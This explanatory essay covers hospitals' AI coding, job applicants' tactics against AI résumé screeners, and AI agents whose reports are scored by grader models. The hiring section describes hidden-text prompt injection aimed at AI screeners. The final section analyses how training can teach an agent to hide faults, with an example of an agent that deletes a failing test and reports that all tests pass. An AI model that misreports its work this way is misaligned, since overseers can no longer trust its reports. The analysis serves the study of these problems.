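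Scribes cannot explain all of the increase at the six systems, because the period begins before most hospitals had them and includes the 2021 change in how doctors set visit levels. Trilliant Health also cites its own earlier figures for physician offices in general, where level 4 visits by established patients rose from 38.5% to 45.0% between 2018 and 2023. That is a rise of 6.5 points in a single level over a shorter period, so practices without scribes may have seen much of the same increase.

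The Peterson Health Technology Institute, a non-profit that evaluates health technology, has mostly gathered opinions. Its *Administrative AI* (2026) grew out of a January meeting of leaders from health systems, insurers, technology companies, investment firms and federal agencies. According to Trang (2026), the institute's director, Caroline Pearson, said that investors, insurers and hospitals agreed in private that scribes were increasing coding intensity. The hospitals' agreement carries some weight because it goes against their interest, but it is not a measurement, and it does not mean that they think the new codes are wrong.

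The institute's October 2026 report concludes that AI will probably make American health care more expensive and wasteful unless government and industry leaders coordinate a response. The report argues that AI tools have spread fastest where they fit a payment system that rewards more services and more paperwork (Owens, *AI's rocky road in health care*, 2026). *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) cites the report's example of a health system whose monthly revenue rose by $1,004 per clinician, about four times the UCSF estimate and well under half of McLeod's. The report is a policy proposal, not a controlled study, and one system's revenue can rise because of extra visits, fuller notes or exaggerated ones.

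### Anaemia after childbirth

Insurers have made the most detailed case against AI-assisted coding. In *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability*, Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues (2026) analysed hospital claims that Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers received between April 2022 and March 2025. They looked for hospitals where billing codes made patients appear sicker but the patients did not receive more treatment, and found an example among women who had just given birth.

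Heavy bleeding after delivery can cause anaemia, and the code for this kind of anaemia can move a woman's stay into a better-paid DRG. Wennberg and colleagues separated the hospitals where the code had become at least 30% more common from the rest. They then compared the code with blood transfusions, which reliably appear in claims.

| Share of maternity stays | April–June 2022 | January–March 2025 |
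|---|---|---|
| Fast-rising hospitals, anaemia code | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-rising hospitals, transfusion | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, anaemia code | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion | 1.1% | 1.1% |

For every 1,000 maternity patients, the fast-rising hospitals added 83 anaemia codes but only 4 transfusions. Their number of anaemia codes per transfusion rose from 5 to about 10.

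Hospitals therefore probably began to use the code for milder cases, but a mild case can still be real. Doctors usually reserve transfusions for severe anaemia and treat milder forms with iron. The fast-rising hospitals also started well below the others. If the other hospitals' 8.2% is roughly the correct rate, about half of the increase merely corrected earlier undercoding. *Insight into a Payer's Perspective*, from RACmonitor, a trade publication for coding specialists, suggests how a sudden jump could happen without AI. Not every hospital's documentation team reviews maternity cases, but teams that do often record this anaemia, especially after caesarean deliveries. A hospital's figures could rise sharply when it starts these reviews.

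One Blue Cross insurer worked with its own obstetrician to audit patients' charts from a hospital system where the code had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity stays between 2022 and 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria for the diagnosis.

If the audited cases were typical of 2024, at least 18.8% of the system's maternity patients had the code without meeting the criteria (0.80 × 23.5). Even if none of the patients coded in 2022 met the criteria either, unsupported codes would account for at least 15.9 points of the 20.6-point rise, or about three quarters. Some of the remaining rise may have come from real cases that the system used to miss. Boston's hospitals showed a similar mixture for kidney failure.

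The audit is much stronger evidence of inflation than the transfusion figures, but it covers one of the most extreme hospital systems in the country. The insurer that did the audit also pays the bills, and Wennberg and colleagues do not say how many charts it reviewed.

This evidence also does not show that AI suggested the codes. Claims do not list the software a hospital used. Wennberg and colleagues rely on timing, surveys in which hospitals reported testing or using AI, and press releases about new tools. They do not report whether the hospitals in the press releases were the ones where anaemia codes rose.

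### The insurers' cost estimates

The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, the insurers' national federation, published the first of its two cost estimates in *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher...*. It estimated about $2.3 billion in spending nationwide, with $663 million for hospital stays and the rest for outpatient care, and said this spending "may be tied" to AI-enabled coding.

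In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield federation estimated that more complex coding had added $942 million to its member insurers' costs between 2023 and 2025. About 70% of this came from secondary diagnoses that moved patients into categories that pay more, according to Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add...* (2026). The federation pointed out that such a diagnosis, for example anaemia after major bowel surgery, may rest on a single laboratory value, which makes it easy for AI to find.

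Wennberg and colleagues estimated the added cost by comparing what insurers paid with what they would have paid if the share of complex stays had not changed. In an invented example, if 47 of every 100 stays are complex at first and 60 are complex later, and a complex stay costs $5,000 more than a simple one, the added cost is 13 × $5,000 = $65,000 per 100 stays. The result is the same whether the 13 patients were sicker or hospitals only coded them differently, and whether or not anyone used AI. Crespin and colleagues found that coded severity was already rising between 2011 and 2019, so some of the recent growth would probably have happened without the new tools.

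The federation's best argument is that hospitals diverged. Among stays that could be coded at more than one level of severity, the share coded as complex rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals with the fastest growth, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the others. Razia Hashmi, the federation's vice president of clinical affairs, asked why one of two similar hospitals with similar patients would diverge. Muoio reports in *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more* (2026) that Hashmi accepted that some of the change might be correct coding but thought upcoding more likely. The divergence counts against explanations that apply equally to every hospital, such as an ageing population. However, the researchers chose the first group for its fast growth, so the two groups were bound to differ in growth.

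### Sicker patients or better records

Hospitals reject the accusation. The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) argues that patients are older and have more chronic disease, and that hospitals now treat simpler cases in outpatient clinics, which leaves sicker people in the wards. It also mentions changes in coding guidelines and stresses clinicians' legal duty to code correctly.

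The association cites a 5% rise in hospitals' *case-mix index* between 2019 and 2024 as evidence that patients are sicker. This index is the average payment weight of a hospital's DRGs, which depend on the diagnoses the hospital codes. If coders record more complications, the index rises even when patients are no sicker, so it can't settle the dispute. The association's general explanations also fit a gradual national rise better than a tripling of one diagnosis among new mothers at some hospitals. Bot Mutiny reports that when the September estimate came out, the association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to judge the tools' effects on quality, access or spending.

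Companies that sell the tools say that AI corrects years of under-documentation (LaPointe, 2026, *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree*). Trilliant Health gives several reasons why doctors may have billed too little, including incomplete notes, poor coding and fear of the False Claims Act, which penalises false bills to the government. The argument is plausible, since Boston's coders missed about 40% of the clear kidney failures in 2005. If it is right, external checks should find that the newly coded patients have the condition, but in the one audit that the insurers describe, most did not.

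Trilliant Health adds that fraud is unlikely because it would take a conspiracy among software vendors or among physicians at unrelated health systems. That may be right about fraud, but billing codes can become inflated at many hospitals without any coordination when those hospitals face the same payment rules and buy similar software.

### Who gains from each answer

Almost everyone who has measured the effect has money at stake in it.

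| Study | How it identified AI use | Comparison group | Financial interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCSF | Observed which physicians adopted a scribe | Physicians who did not adopt one | UCSF bills for its physicians' work |
| Frost and colleagues | Observed how often each clinician used the scribe | None | McLeod staff wrote the study, and the vendor charged no usage fees during the pilot |
| Trilliant Health | Relied on public announcements | None | The company sells data and analysis to the health-care industry |
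| Wennberg and colleagues | Inferred it from timing, surveys and press releases | Hospitals with slower growth in the same codes | Blue Cross insurers pay the claims |

Only the first two studies observed AI use directly, and both were about scribes in outpatient care. Neither examined the tools that search hospital charts, which the anaemia dispute is about.

The American Hospital Association represents the organisations that receive the extra payments, but it makes a fair point that insurers gain from recorded illness when it raises what Medicare pays them and lose when it raises what they pay hospitals. The association also complains that some insurers automatically pay for a lower level of care than the hospital billed. Vendors advertise the extra revenue. Wennberg and colleagues quote one scribe vendor's claim of an additional $13,000 per clinician per year, more than four times the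 UCSF estimate, and a coding vendor's promise of a fivefold return.

The GAO, which neither pays nor collects these bills, calls the overall effect on health spending uncertain. The tools could raise spending by capturing more diagnoses and services, or lower it by reducing paperwork and the number of staff who do it. The GAO also found few independent studies of the tools' accuracy. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health is leading a nationwide study of AI scribes and health-care costs.

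### Doubt in the draft and in the final note

Unlike the payment studies, *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) looks at the wording of the notes. It compares AI drafts with the notes that clinicians signed, using 62,811 pairs of note sections from outpatient clinics in the University of California's health system, which was testing scribes from two vendors. In the passages that clinicians had reworded, it counts 536 *hedging* terms, most of which express doubt, such as "likely" and "maybe".

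In the text they reworded, clinicians added hedging to 4,803 sections where the draft wording had none and removed all hedging from 3,135. In about 90% of sections they did neither. Their most common substitution was to replace "likely" with "possibly", which they did 71 times. The reverse was not among the ten most common substitutions, so it happened at most 19 times.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the edits tended to add uncertainty, but much of the increase reflects longer text. The reworded passages grew from an average of 3.8 words per section to 5.45, so hedging terms rose only from about 2.9 to 3.0 per 100 words. The word list also includes common words like "or" and "if", and it has 386 terms for uncertainty against 46 for certainty, so almost any added text is likely to count as more uncertain. The substitutions of "possibly" for "likely" are better evidence that some drafts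 sounded too sure, though they are rare.

A word like "probable" can determine which code a clinic may use. HCC Buddy's *AI scribe drafts can read more certain than the visit was* (2026), a guide for coders, explains that US rules forbid outpatient coders to code a diagnosis described as "probable" or "suspected". If the note reads "probable heart failure", the coder must code a symptom such as breathlessness instead. If an AI draft reads "heart failure" and the doctor signs it, the coder can code the disease. For a member of a private Medicare Advantage plan, that code can raise the risk score and therefore the payment to the plan. For hospital stays, coders treat a diagnosis that is still "probable" at discharge as if the doctor had confirmed it, so removing the word doesn't change the code.

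An outpatient doctor who wanted more codes would therefore delete hedges. The clinicians in this study added hedges somewhat more often than they deleted them, which suggests that payment was not their main reason for editing. They may have wanted to be accurate, or to protect themselves. In earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite, clinicians said a phrase such as "low suspicion" could help them legally. The study did not follow the notes to the coders, so it can't show how many overconfident drafts clinicians signed unchanged, or whether any led to a wrong code.

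### What AI drafts leave out

A scribe that works from a recording can miss whatever nobody says aloud, such as a physical finding or the doctor's reasons for ruling out a disease. Zhou and colleagues counted clinicians' edits, though they did not set out to measure omissions. Across the 62,811 sections, clinicians inserted 165,939 sentences (about 2.6 per section), deleted 216,199 (about 3.4 per section) and reworded 52,542.

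Some insertions don't correct an omission in the draft. The researchers matched sentences by similarity, so a heavily rewritten sentence counts as one deletion and one insertion. Clinicians may also add a test result that arrived after the conversation, or delete a remark that was true but unimportant. They inserted an average of 40 words per section, though the amount varied widely. These figures show that clinicians often changed the drafts substantially, but they don't measure how many important facts the drafts had missed.

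Some omissions reduce payment. If a draft leaves out a chronic illness that the doctor treated, the visit may be billed at a lower level, and a Medicare Advantage plan may lose a diagnosis from the patient's risk score. Hospitals, insurers and vendors therefore have reason to find and fix these gaps. They have less reason to look for a missing explanation of why a patient stopped taking a drug, which doesn't affect billing but which the next doctor may need. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of workers with several tasks predicts that such details will get less attention, though Zhou and colleagues did not count them separately from billable ones.

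To find omissions in a note, a reviewer needs to know what people said during the visit. According to GAO, some scribes keep neither the recording nor the transcript. Without either, the reviewer can compare the claim with the note but can't check whether the note reflects the conversation.

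## Job applicants who expect an AI screener

Job applicants rarely know whether or how an employer's software will score them, so they have to guess, whereas a hospital's billing department can look up the rule that sets its payments. Researchers can also run randomised experiments on applicants much more easily than on hospitals or listed companies.

### What applicant tracking systems do

An *applicant tracking system* is software that employers use to collect job applications. *The new arms race*, an article from the job site College Recruiter, explains that most of these systems extract the text of a résumé, match it to the job's criteria, and rank candidates or route them to a person. Recruiters can also search the stored applications.

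Simple matching software compares the words in the résumé with those in the job advertisement. It may not recognise that a "software developer" and a "software engineer" do the same job, as Xu, Yamamoto and Morishima point out in *AutoScreen-FW* (2026). An applicant who switches to the employer's term is only restating a true fact in words the software can match. Language models usually recognise synonyms, so applicants screened by them have less reason to switch terms.

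Only two of 25 American recruiters interviewed by Enhancv, a company that sells résumé tools, had switched on automatic rejection based on a résumé's content, according to Customer Service Manager's *The ATS Myth is Costing Your Contact Centre Talent*. Williams (2025) also reports on the interviews in *Study reveals ATS rarely auto-rejects CVs, debunks 75% myth*. Many applicants believe that applicant tracking systems (ATS) automatically reject 75% of résumés before a person sees them, and the interviews are better evidence than that figure seems to have behind it. But the sample is so small that, even if Enhancv had picked the recruiters at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 26%. That is also a share of recruiters, not résumés, and a few very large employers could reject a great many.

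Software rejects some applicants outright. Oregon State University's *Why You Didn't Hear Back* (2025) describes "knockout questions", such as whether the applicant may legally work in the country, where the wrong answer can end the application. It adds that a low rank can have the same effect. If 400 people apply and the recruiter opens only the top 50 applications, the ranking has in effect rejected the other 350. Applicants therefore have a reason to write for the software even when it never formally rejects anyone.

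### Telling people that an AI will assess them

*AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies, with 13,342 participants, testing whether people present themselves differently to an AI. In one, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that an AI would assess how they approached a task, and the other half that a person would. They told neither group what the task was or how the assessor would score it.

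On seven-point scales, people who expected an AI described their approach as more analytical (6.00 versus 5.59) and less intuitive (4.20 versus 4.82). Each difference is a little over 0.4 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. They also thought their assessor emphasized analytical qualities more (5.79 versus 4.19). In a representative American sample of 1,166 people who imagined applying for a job, the effect was 0.30 standard deviations, and it was stronger among younger people.

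Later experiments offered a real reward, such as a place in a paid research pool. Participants ranked eight of their attributes, four analytical and four intuitive, from most to least important. The positions of the four analytical attributes add up to between 10, if they fill the top four places, and 26, if they fill the bottom four. The table shows the median sum in each group.

| What the third group learned or did | Participants | Person assesses | Algorithm assesses | Third group |
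|---|---|---|---|---|
| No third group | 1,789 | 18 | 16 | |
| Wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm could be wrong | 2,321 | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Wrote down why an algorithm might focus on emotion and intuition | 2,370 | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Learned that AI handles the first stages and a person decides | 2,370 | 20 | 18 | 19 |

A difference of two is modest. Moving one analytical attribute up by two places past intuitive ones would produce it.

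This design nearly isolates the effect of expecting a machine reader, because the two main groups differed only in the assessor they expected and nobody saw a scoring rule. The middle rows of the table also show that people told only that an AI will assess them assume it rewards analysis, and that the effect disappears or reverses once they question that assumption. The experiments therefore show that people respond to a scoring rule they have imagined, which may be wrong, not that they feel freer to mislead a machine.

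### Who would be selected

In another of the studies, 1,138 people described themselves twice, at least four days apart. The first time, some of them were not being assessed. Their average analytical score was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for those who expected a person to assess them and 5.85 for those who expected an AI. People described themselves as more analytical when they expected either assessor, but the AI raised the score more than twice as much as the person did (0.43 against 0.18). Goergen and colleagues treat the score without assessment as an approximation of the truth, but it is still a self-description, and nobody tested how analytical these people really were.

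Participants who met both kinds of assessor scored an average of 6.00 with the AI and 5.52 with the person. If an employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27% of participants would get the job only when an AI assessed them. The researchers chose that cut-off as an illustration, and because it equals the average score under AI assessment, a small shift moves many people across it. Some participants would also have crossed it by chance, because people rarely answer the same questions identically twice. An employer with a fixed number of places would raise the cut-off, so the harm depends on some applicants shifting more than others, as in the models of muddled information.

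Evidence from real applicants supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Goergen and colleagues posted two versions of a job for an event planner on the freelancing site Upwork. Among the 278 applicants, those told that an AI would assess them rated themselves 4.41 for analytical thinking, compared with 4.02 among those told that a person would, but the researchers could not guarantee random assignment. In a survey of 1,421 people who had taken a recruitment company's game-based tests, those who suspected that an algorithm was assessing them were slightly more likely to say they had adjusted their behaviour (a correlation of 0.12).

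### Correcting the errors in a résumé

Applicants who try to sound more analytical change the content of their applications, while others only tidy the prose. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2025) tested the effect of better writing in *Algorithmic writing assistance on jobseekers' resumes increases hires*, a randomised trial on a large online labour market. Human employers read the resumes and the platform's ranking ignored writing quality, so the trial cannot show how software responds to better writing. It does test whether employers make worse hiring decisions when a program has improved the writing.

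In June and July 2021, 480,948 new jobseekers registered on the platform. A randomly chosen half got a tool that underlined likely errors in their profile, which served as their résumé, and suggested corrections, but could not write text for them. The main comparison covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile that the platform approved. An early version of the paper, van Inwegen, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), reports that within about a month, employers had hired 3.1% of the people without the tool and 3.3% of those with it, an increase of 8% (95% confidence interval 3% to 13%). In the final version, hired workers who had the tool also earned 10% more per hour than hired workers who did not.

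Wiles and colleagues compare two explanations for why employers value good writing. On the *signalling* view, good writing is evidence of a careful worker, so a tool that helps careless people write well should lead employers to hire them and regret it. On the *clarity* view, good writing only makes a worker's real skills easier to see, so employers should be as satisfied as before. Employers rated workers with the tool 8.84 out of 10 on average and the others 8.835, and were just as likely to rehire either group. The researchers conclude that the evidence favours the clarity view.

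That conclusion is plausible, but the ratings support it only weakly. The tool accounted for only about one in 14 hires in its group. If those extra workers had earned ratings one point lower than the rest, the group's average would have fallen by about 0.07, which is within the margin of error of 0.10. According to the early version, the trial could probably have detected extra hires who were only 0.2 standard deviations worse, which is hard to reconcile with this calculation. The platform also funded two of the three researchers.

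The changes to the text were small. The tool raised the share of correctly spelled words by 0.09 percentage points, or one fewer misspelling for every 16 résumés of average length. It had larger effects on some other errors, such as confusing similar words, and it did not make résumés longer. The trial is therefore evidence that clearer wording can help both sides, but it provides little evidence about tools that add or embellish claims.

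### Cover letters before and after AI writing

A generative tool can write a letter that looks as if the applicant had studied the job. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examines what happened to such letters on Freelancer.com, where workers bid for short jobs and attach a written proposal. The data cover 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs with budgets of $30 to $250, from January 2021 to July 2024. The platform introduced its own AI writing tool in April 2023, about five months after the launch of ChatGPT.

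The researchers had a language model answer nine questions about each letter, such as whether the worker had clearly read the details of the job. They combined the answers into a score from 0 to 18 that gave most weight to tailoring. They gave no tailoring credit to letters that a worker had copied almost unchanged from another application. They measured effort as the time between opening the job's page and applying.

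| | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average letter score | 5.16 | 7.50 |
| Price cut that raises the chance of being hired as much as a better letter | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of finishing the job with a five-star rating, per extra point of letter score | +1.7 percentage points | None |

A "better letter" here is one whose score is one standard deviation higher. Letters that workers wrote with the platform's tool averaged 11.88.

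Before ChatGPT, workers who spent longer on an application usually wrote a more tailored letter and were more likely to do the job well. The average application took only a minute and a half, so even a little effort was informative. When workers used the platform's tool, the letters that took longest scored lower for tailoring. Time spent still predicted good work in 2024, but employers can't see how long an applicant spent. Scores varied more than before, so employers could still tell letters apart, but the differences no longer helped them predict who would do the job well.

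A letter like this can be inflated without containing a false statement, because it suggests attention to the job that the worker never gave. Before ChatGPT, employers on Freelancer.com valued tailoring but placed no clear value on general qualities such as correct grammar and a professional tone. Tailored letters were useful largely because they took effort, so they lose much of that usefulness when software writes them. A résumé that lists real skills stays useful when software makes it easier to read.

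Galdin and Silbert estimated the effect on hiring with a model in which more able workers find it easier to put effort into an application. They fitted the model to data from before ChatGPT, then simulated the same market without informative letters. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often, and average wages fell by 5%. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they lost out when employers had to choose mostly on price. Reputation scores and other visible facts explained only about 3% of the variation in ability, so they did not make up for the loss of informative letters.

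The simulation probably overstates what has happened so far. It assumes that letters carry no information, whereas employers in 2024 still put some value on good ones. It also gives employers no new way to judge applicants, such as a short test. The model estimates ability from effort and bids, so nobody independently tested the applicants it places in the "top fifth".

### Language models that prefer résumés written by language models

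The employers on Freelancer.com became less impressed by polished letters, but a language model that screens applications may not. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. They removed the summary at the top of each résumé and had several models each write a new one from the rest of the text. Each model then chose between its own summary and the original, without being told which was which.

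Most models strongly preferred their own summaries. After adjusting for features such as length, tone and vocabulary, the researchers measured a preference of 67% to 82% in the larger models. Each figure is the share of the time a model would choose its own summary minus the share it would choose the original. OpenAI's GPT-4o, at 82%, would choose its own about 91% of the time and the original 9% of the time. The preference mostly persisted when the models only polished the original summary.

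Models might choose their own summaries because they are better written, and a statistical adjustment may not capture everything that makes a summary good. The researchers therefore asked 18 people to compare summaries, with three people for each pairing of sources. Models chose their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the original. This check is useful but small, since each person judged only 30 pairs.

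In a simulated shortlisting, a model picked four finalists from ten résumés. Each of five people had two versions in the pool, one with the original summary and one with a summary the model wrote. Across 24 occupations, the versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the list. The gap was widest in fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture.

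A screener that favours rewritten summaries penalises applicants who do not adapt, because a shortlist has a fixed number of places. When one applicant gains a place with a rewritten summary, another loses one, and that can be someone whose own summary was accurate and clear. Applicants who would rather leave their records alone then come under pressure to change them, as French hospitals did under their fixed budget, even though a model's summary may contain no new facts.

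Applicants may not need to guess which model the employer uses. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, and preferences between different models' writing were generally weaker and less consistent than the preference for AI writing over human writing. Part of the effect may therefore be a preference for a style that many language models share.

Xu and colleagues also tested two remedies. Instructing the screener to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the text cut GPT-4o's preference from 82% to 61%, and that of Meta's LLaMA 3.3 from 79% to 30%. Having two much smaller models vote alongside GPT-4o cut its preference to 30%, but part of that drop may have occurred only because the extra votes made the shortlist more random. Replacing the small models with two coin flips would already lower the preference to about 41%.

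The experiment has other limits. The models received only the two summaries, with no job description or work history, so they had little besides style to compare. A screener that reads the whole résumé might give the summary less weight. The models are also now old, and newer ones may behave differently. The study did not observe any real employer's decisions.

### Keyword stuffing and hidden text

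Some applicants go further than rewriting and load a résumé with terms from the job advertisement, whether or not the terms describe them. This is called *keyword stuffing*. Applicants can also add hidden text that software reads but a person does not see. This text may contain keywords or, more recently, instructions meant to influence an AI screener, which is called *prompt injection*.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely, even from the same company. Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed more than 4,100 jobseekers, recruiters and hiring managers in four countries for a report it announced in *An AI Trust Crisis* (2025). Of the 1,200 American jobseekers, 41% said they had used hidden text to get past AI filters, and 52% of the rest were considering it, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Survey*. Among hiring managers, 22% had caught someone doing it. But Greenhouse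 also said that 1% of the résumés it processed in the first half of 2025 contained hidden messages, as Entrepreneur reports.

The two figures measure different things. A person who tried the trick in one of 40 applications would count fully in the survey but hardly at all in the résumé count. Detection software also misses some cases. But some respondents may have misunderstood the survey question, perhaps thinking it covered any use of AI or keywords to get past a filter. The résumé count is the better guide to how many résumés contain hidden text because it doesn't rely on self-reports.

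ManpowerGroup, a large staffing company, finds hidden text in about 100,000 résumés a year, roughly 10% of those it scans with AI. Its head of AI told The Independent that the share among all résumés was probably a "single digit percentage". ManpowerGroup has an interest in showing that its software catches cheats, so it is not a neutral source. *Thwarting Hidden Resume Hacks Targeting AI Hiring Tools*, a study by Duke University researchers, examined 200,000 real résumés and found the practice spreading quickly. The study is the best prospect for independent figures, but the researchers obtained the résumés from hireEZ, a recruitment software company.

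Evidence that hidden text gets people hired is much weaker. College Recruiter mentions tests in which extra keywords moved a résumé up the ranking, sometimes by ten places or more, but does not identify the tests. A higher rank may only bring the résumé to a recruiter who notices the trick, since some systems display the extracted text, including the hidden words. ManpowerGroup's chief innovation officer has said that the trick works and might explain "10% or 15% of the variability" between accepted and rejected résumés. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), writing in Fortune, repeats the estimate without supporting data and quotes warnings that employers may blacklist applicants they catch.

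A British recruiter found hidden text in an application, and the applicant did not get the job. The recruiter told The New York Times that some managers admire the ingenuity while others consider it deceitful (*Recruiters use AI to scan resumes. Applicants are trying to trick it*, 2025).

No credible study appears to show that keyword stuffing or hidden text gets applicants hired. A convincing test would have to randomly assign these tricks to otherwise similar applications and track which ones led to job offers. Applicants who used a trick and were hired cannot tell whether it helped, because they don't know whether the same résumé would have succeeded without it.

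## AI models whose written reports are graded by other models

Language models write records as well as screen them. After finishing a task, a model usually describes what it did, and a second model often scores the description. A *grader* is a program, often a language model, that scores an AI model's output in training or evaluation. Job applicants seldom learn how software scored their résumés, but a model in training makes huge numbers of attempts, and the grader's scores change how the model writes next time.

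### When the grader sees only the report

Graders can check some work directly. For example, a grader can run a program the model wrote on test cases, though this checks only what the tests cover. For much other work, the grader has only the model's own account of what it did.

Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, to repair its payment software. The agent runs 300 commands, deletes a test that keeps failing, and writes in its summary that all tests now pass. The statement is true, but a grader that reads only the summary cannot learn that a test was deleted. The command log would show the deletion, but logs are long and take a lot of compute to read.

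A research report has the same weakness, because the reader sees tables of results but not the experiments. Some graders mark answers against a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain. If a rubric gives two marks for discussing the limits of the evidence, a few stock caveats may earn the same marks as a thoughtful paragraph. In a self-assessment, the model states how confident it is or whether it broke any instructions, and the grader depends entirely on what the model discloses.

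### A lower fault rate with the same faults

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 runs of a task, and 100 of them contain a fault. A reader model goes through the agent's reports and catches 90% of the faults they disclose. It catches none of the faults they leave out, and it raises no false alarms. Then

measured fault rate = true fault rate × share disclosed × share of disclosed faults caught

If the agent discloses 80% of its faults, the measured rate is 10% × 0.8 × 0.9 = 7.2%. If disclosure falls to 40%, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, while the true rate stays at 10%.

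| | Runs with a fault | Faults disclosed | Faults caught | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 80 | 72 | 7.2% |
| Disclosure halves | 100 | 40 | 36 | 3.6% |
| Faults halve instead | 50 | 40 | 36 | 3.6% |

A developer who sees only the last column can't tell whether the agent has become more reliable or is disclosing fewer of its faults. A better reader would not help much, since even one that caught every disclosed fault would measure only 4.0% in the second row. If the reader also detected a tenth of the undisclosed faults from other clues in the text, the first two rates would be 7.4% and 4.2%.

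Measured rates can also rank agents in the wrong order. An agent with faults in 6% of its runs that discloses 90% of them gets a measured rate of 4.9%. It looks worse than the agent in the second row, which has more faults and hides most of them. This is another case of what Frankel and Kartik call muddled information, except that here the agents differ in how much they leave out rather than in their ability to game the measure.

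### Training, guesses about the reader, and biased readers

Training could reduce disclosure of faults from 80% to 40%. In *reinforcement learning*, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If reports that omit faults score better, later versions of the model will omit more faults.

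A model can also adapt during a single task if it infers, from its instructions or a file it finds, that a particular grader will read the report. It may then write what it expects that grader to like. The people who described themselves as more analytical to an AI assessor did something similar, based on a scoring rule they had imagined.

A grader that favors a certain style gives misleadingly high scores to writers who already use it, even if no writer adapts. There is no recording shift in this case, because the texts are the same as they would have been for any other reader.

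Each cause calls for a different experiment. Researchers can detect the effect of training by comparing reports from earlier and later versions of a model, given the same task and the same information about the reader. They can test whether a model adapts its reports to the reader by giving one version the same task and changing only what it is told about the reader. They can detect bias in the reader by comparing its scores with those of a better judge on the same texts.

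The causes can reinforce one another. If a developer trains a model using a biased grader, the model learns to habitually write the kind of report the grader scores too highly. Training can also reward the model for working out what the grader will score highly.

### How a habit spreads in training

Biologists have a formula for how selection changes a population, which George Price published in 1970. In its simplest form, applied to a habit that a report either shows or doesn't, it is

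change in the habit's share = covariance of habit and score / average score

The covariance here is the share of reports with the habit, times the share without it, times the difference between their average scores. Suppose 80% of reports on faulty runs disclose the fault and score 5 on average, while the other 20% do not and score 6. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.2 × (5 − 6) = −0.16, and the average score is 5.2. Dividing the covariance by the average score gives a fall in disclosure of about 3 percentage points, to 76.9%. If each round of training scales the share of each kind of report in proportion to its average score, disclosure reaches 39% after ten rounds. A one-point difference in score therefore produces roughly the same fall as in the fault example.

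*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests how well Price's equation describes real training algorithms. Its simplest experiment replaces the language model with a *tabular policy*, a list of the probabilities of each possible answer to each prompt. The researchers labelled each answer as having a trait or not, and varied how common the trait was at the start and how strongly it correlated with quality. They then trained the policy with GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. The equation tracked the spread of the trait very closely.

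They also applied the equation to small language models. This is harder because nobody can list every possible answer, so they have to estimate the trait level using a program that scores each answer for the trait. If that program doesn't detect tactful omissions, the equation won't account for them either.

The experiments also confirm that a trait cannot spread unless some answers already show it, however well it would score. If a model disclosed every fault, training would have no silent reports to reward. But even if only one report in a thousand omits the fault, silent reports become as common as candid ones after about 38 rounds, with scores of 5 and 6 as before.

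Grading can make a feature of reports more or less common even if the grader doesn't score it. This effect, called "hitchhiking", occurs when the feature covaries with something the grader does score, whatever the reason. Suppose a grader gives shorter reports higher scores and doesn't score disclosure. Describing a fault takes a few extra sentences, so reports that disclose faults will score slightly lower, and disclosure will decline. A developer who reads the grader's instructions would find nothing wrong with them.

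Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, studies the same question on a larger scale. Its authors come from Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common, and tests it on several reinforcement learning set-ups. One of the framework's predictions is that, with the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments.

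Suppose, using invented numbers, that training lasts 1,000 rounds. If all the rounds use one kind of task, a trick that works only on that task gets 1,000 chances to earn a reward, and so does the general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the rounds cover 100 kinds of task, each special trick gets about 10 chances, while the general strategy still gets 1,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion from a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reasoning about reward become dominant even if it is very rare at the start.

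Developers usually add variety so that a model will learn skills that carry over to new tasks. If the prediction holds, this sensible practice has an unwelcome side effect. The toy model is only a hypothesis about real systems. The framework is better tested, but it can track only the traits that researchers think to define and measure, and it is harder to measure whether a report omits something awkward than whether it uses a certain phrase.

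### Selection without a strategy

The comparison with human writers fails here because models of strategic writers assume that somebody weighs the benefits of a change against its drawbacks, and nobody did so in the ten rounds above. An AI model can come to omit faults because reports that omitted them scored well, without intending to deceive or even representing the grader.

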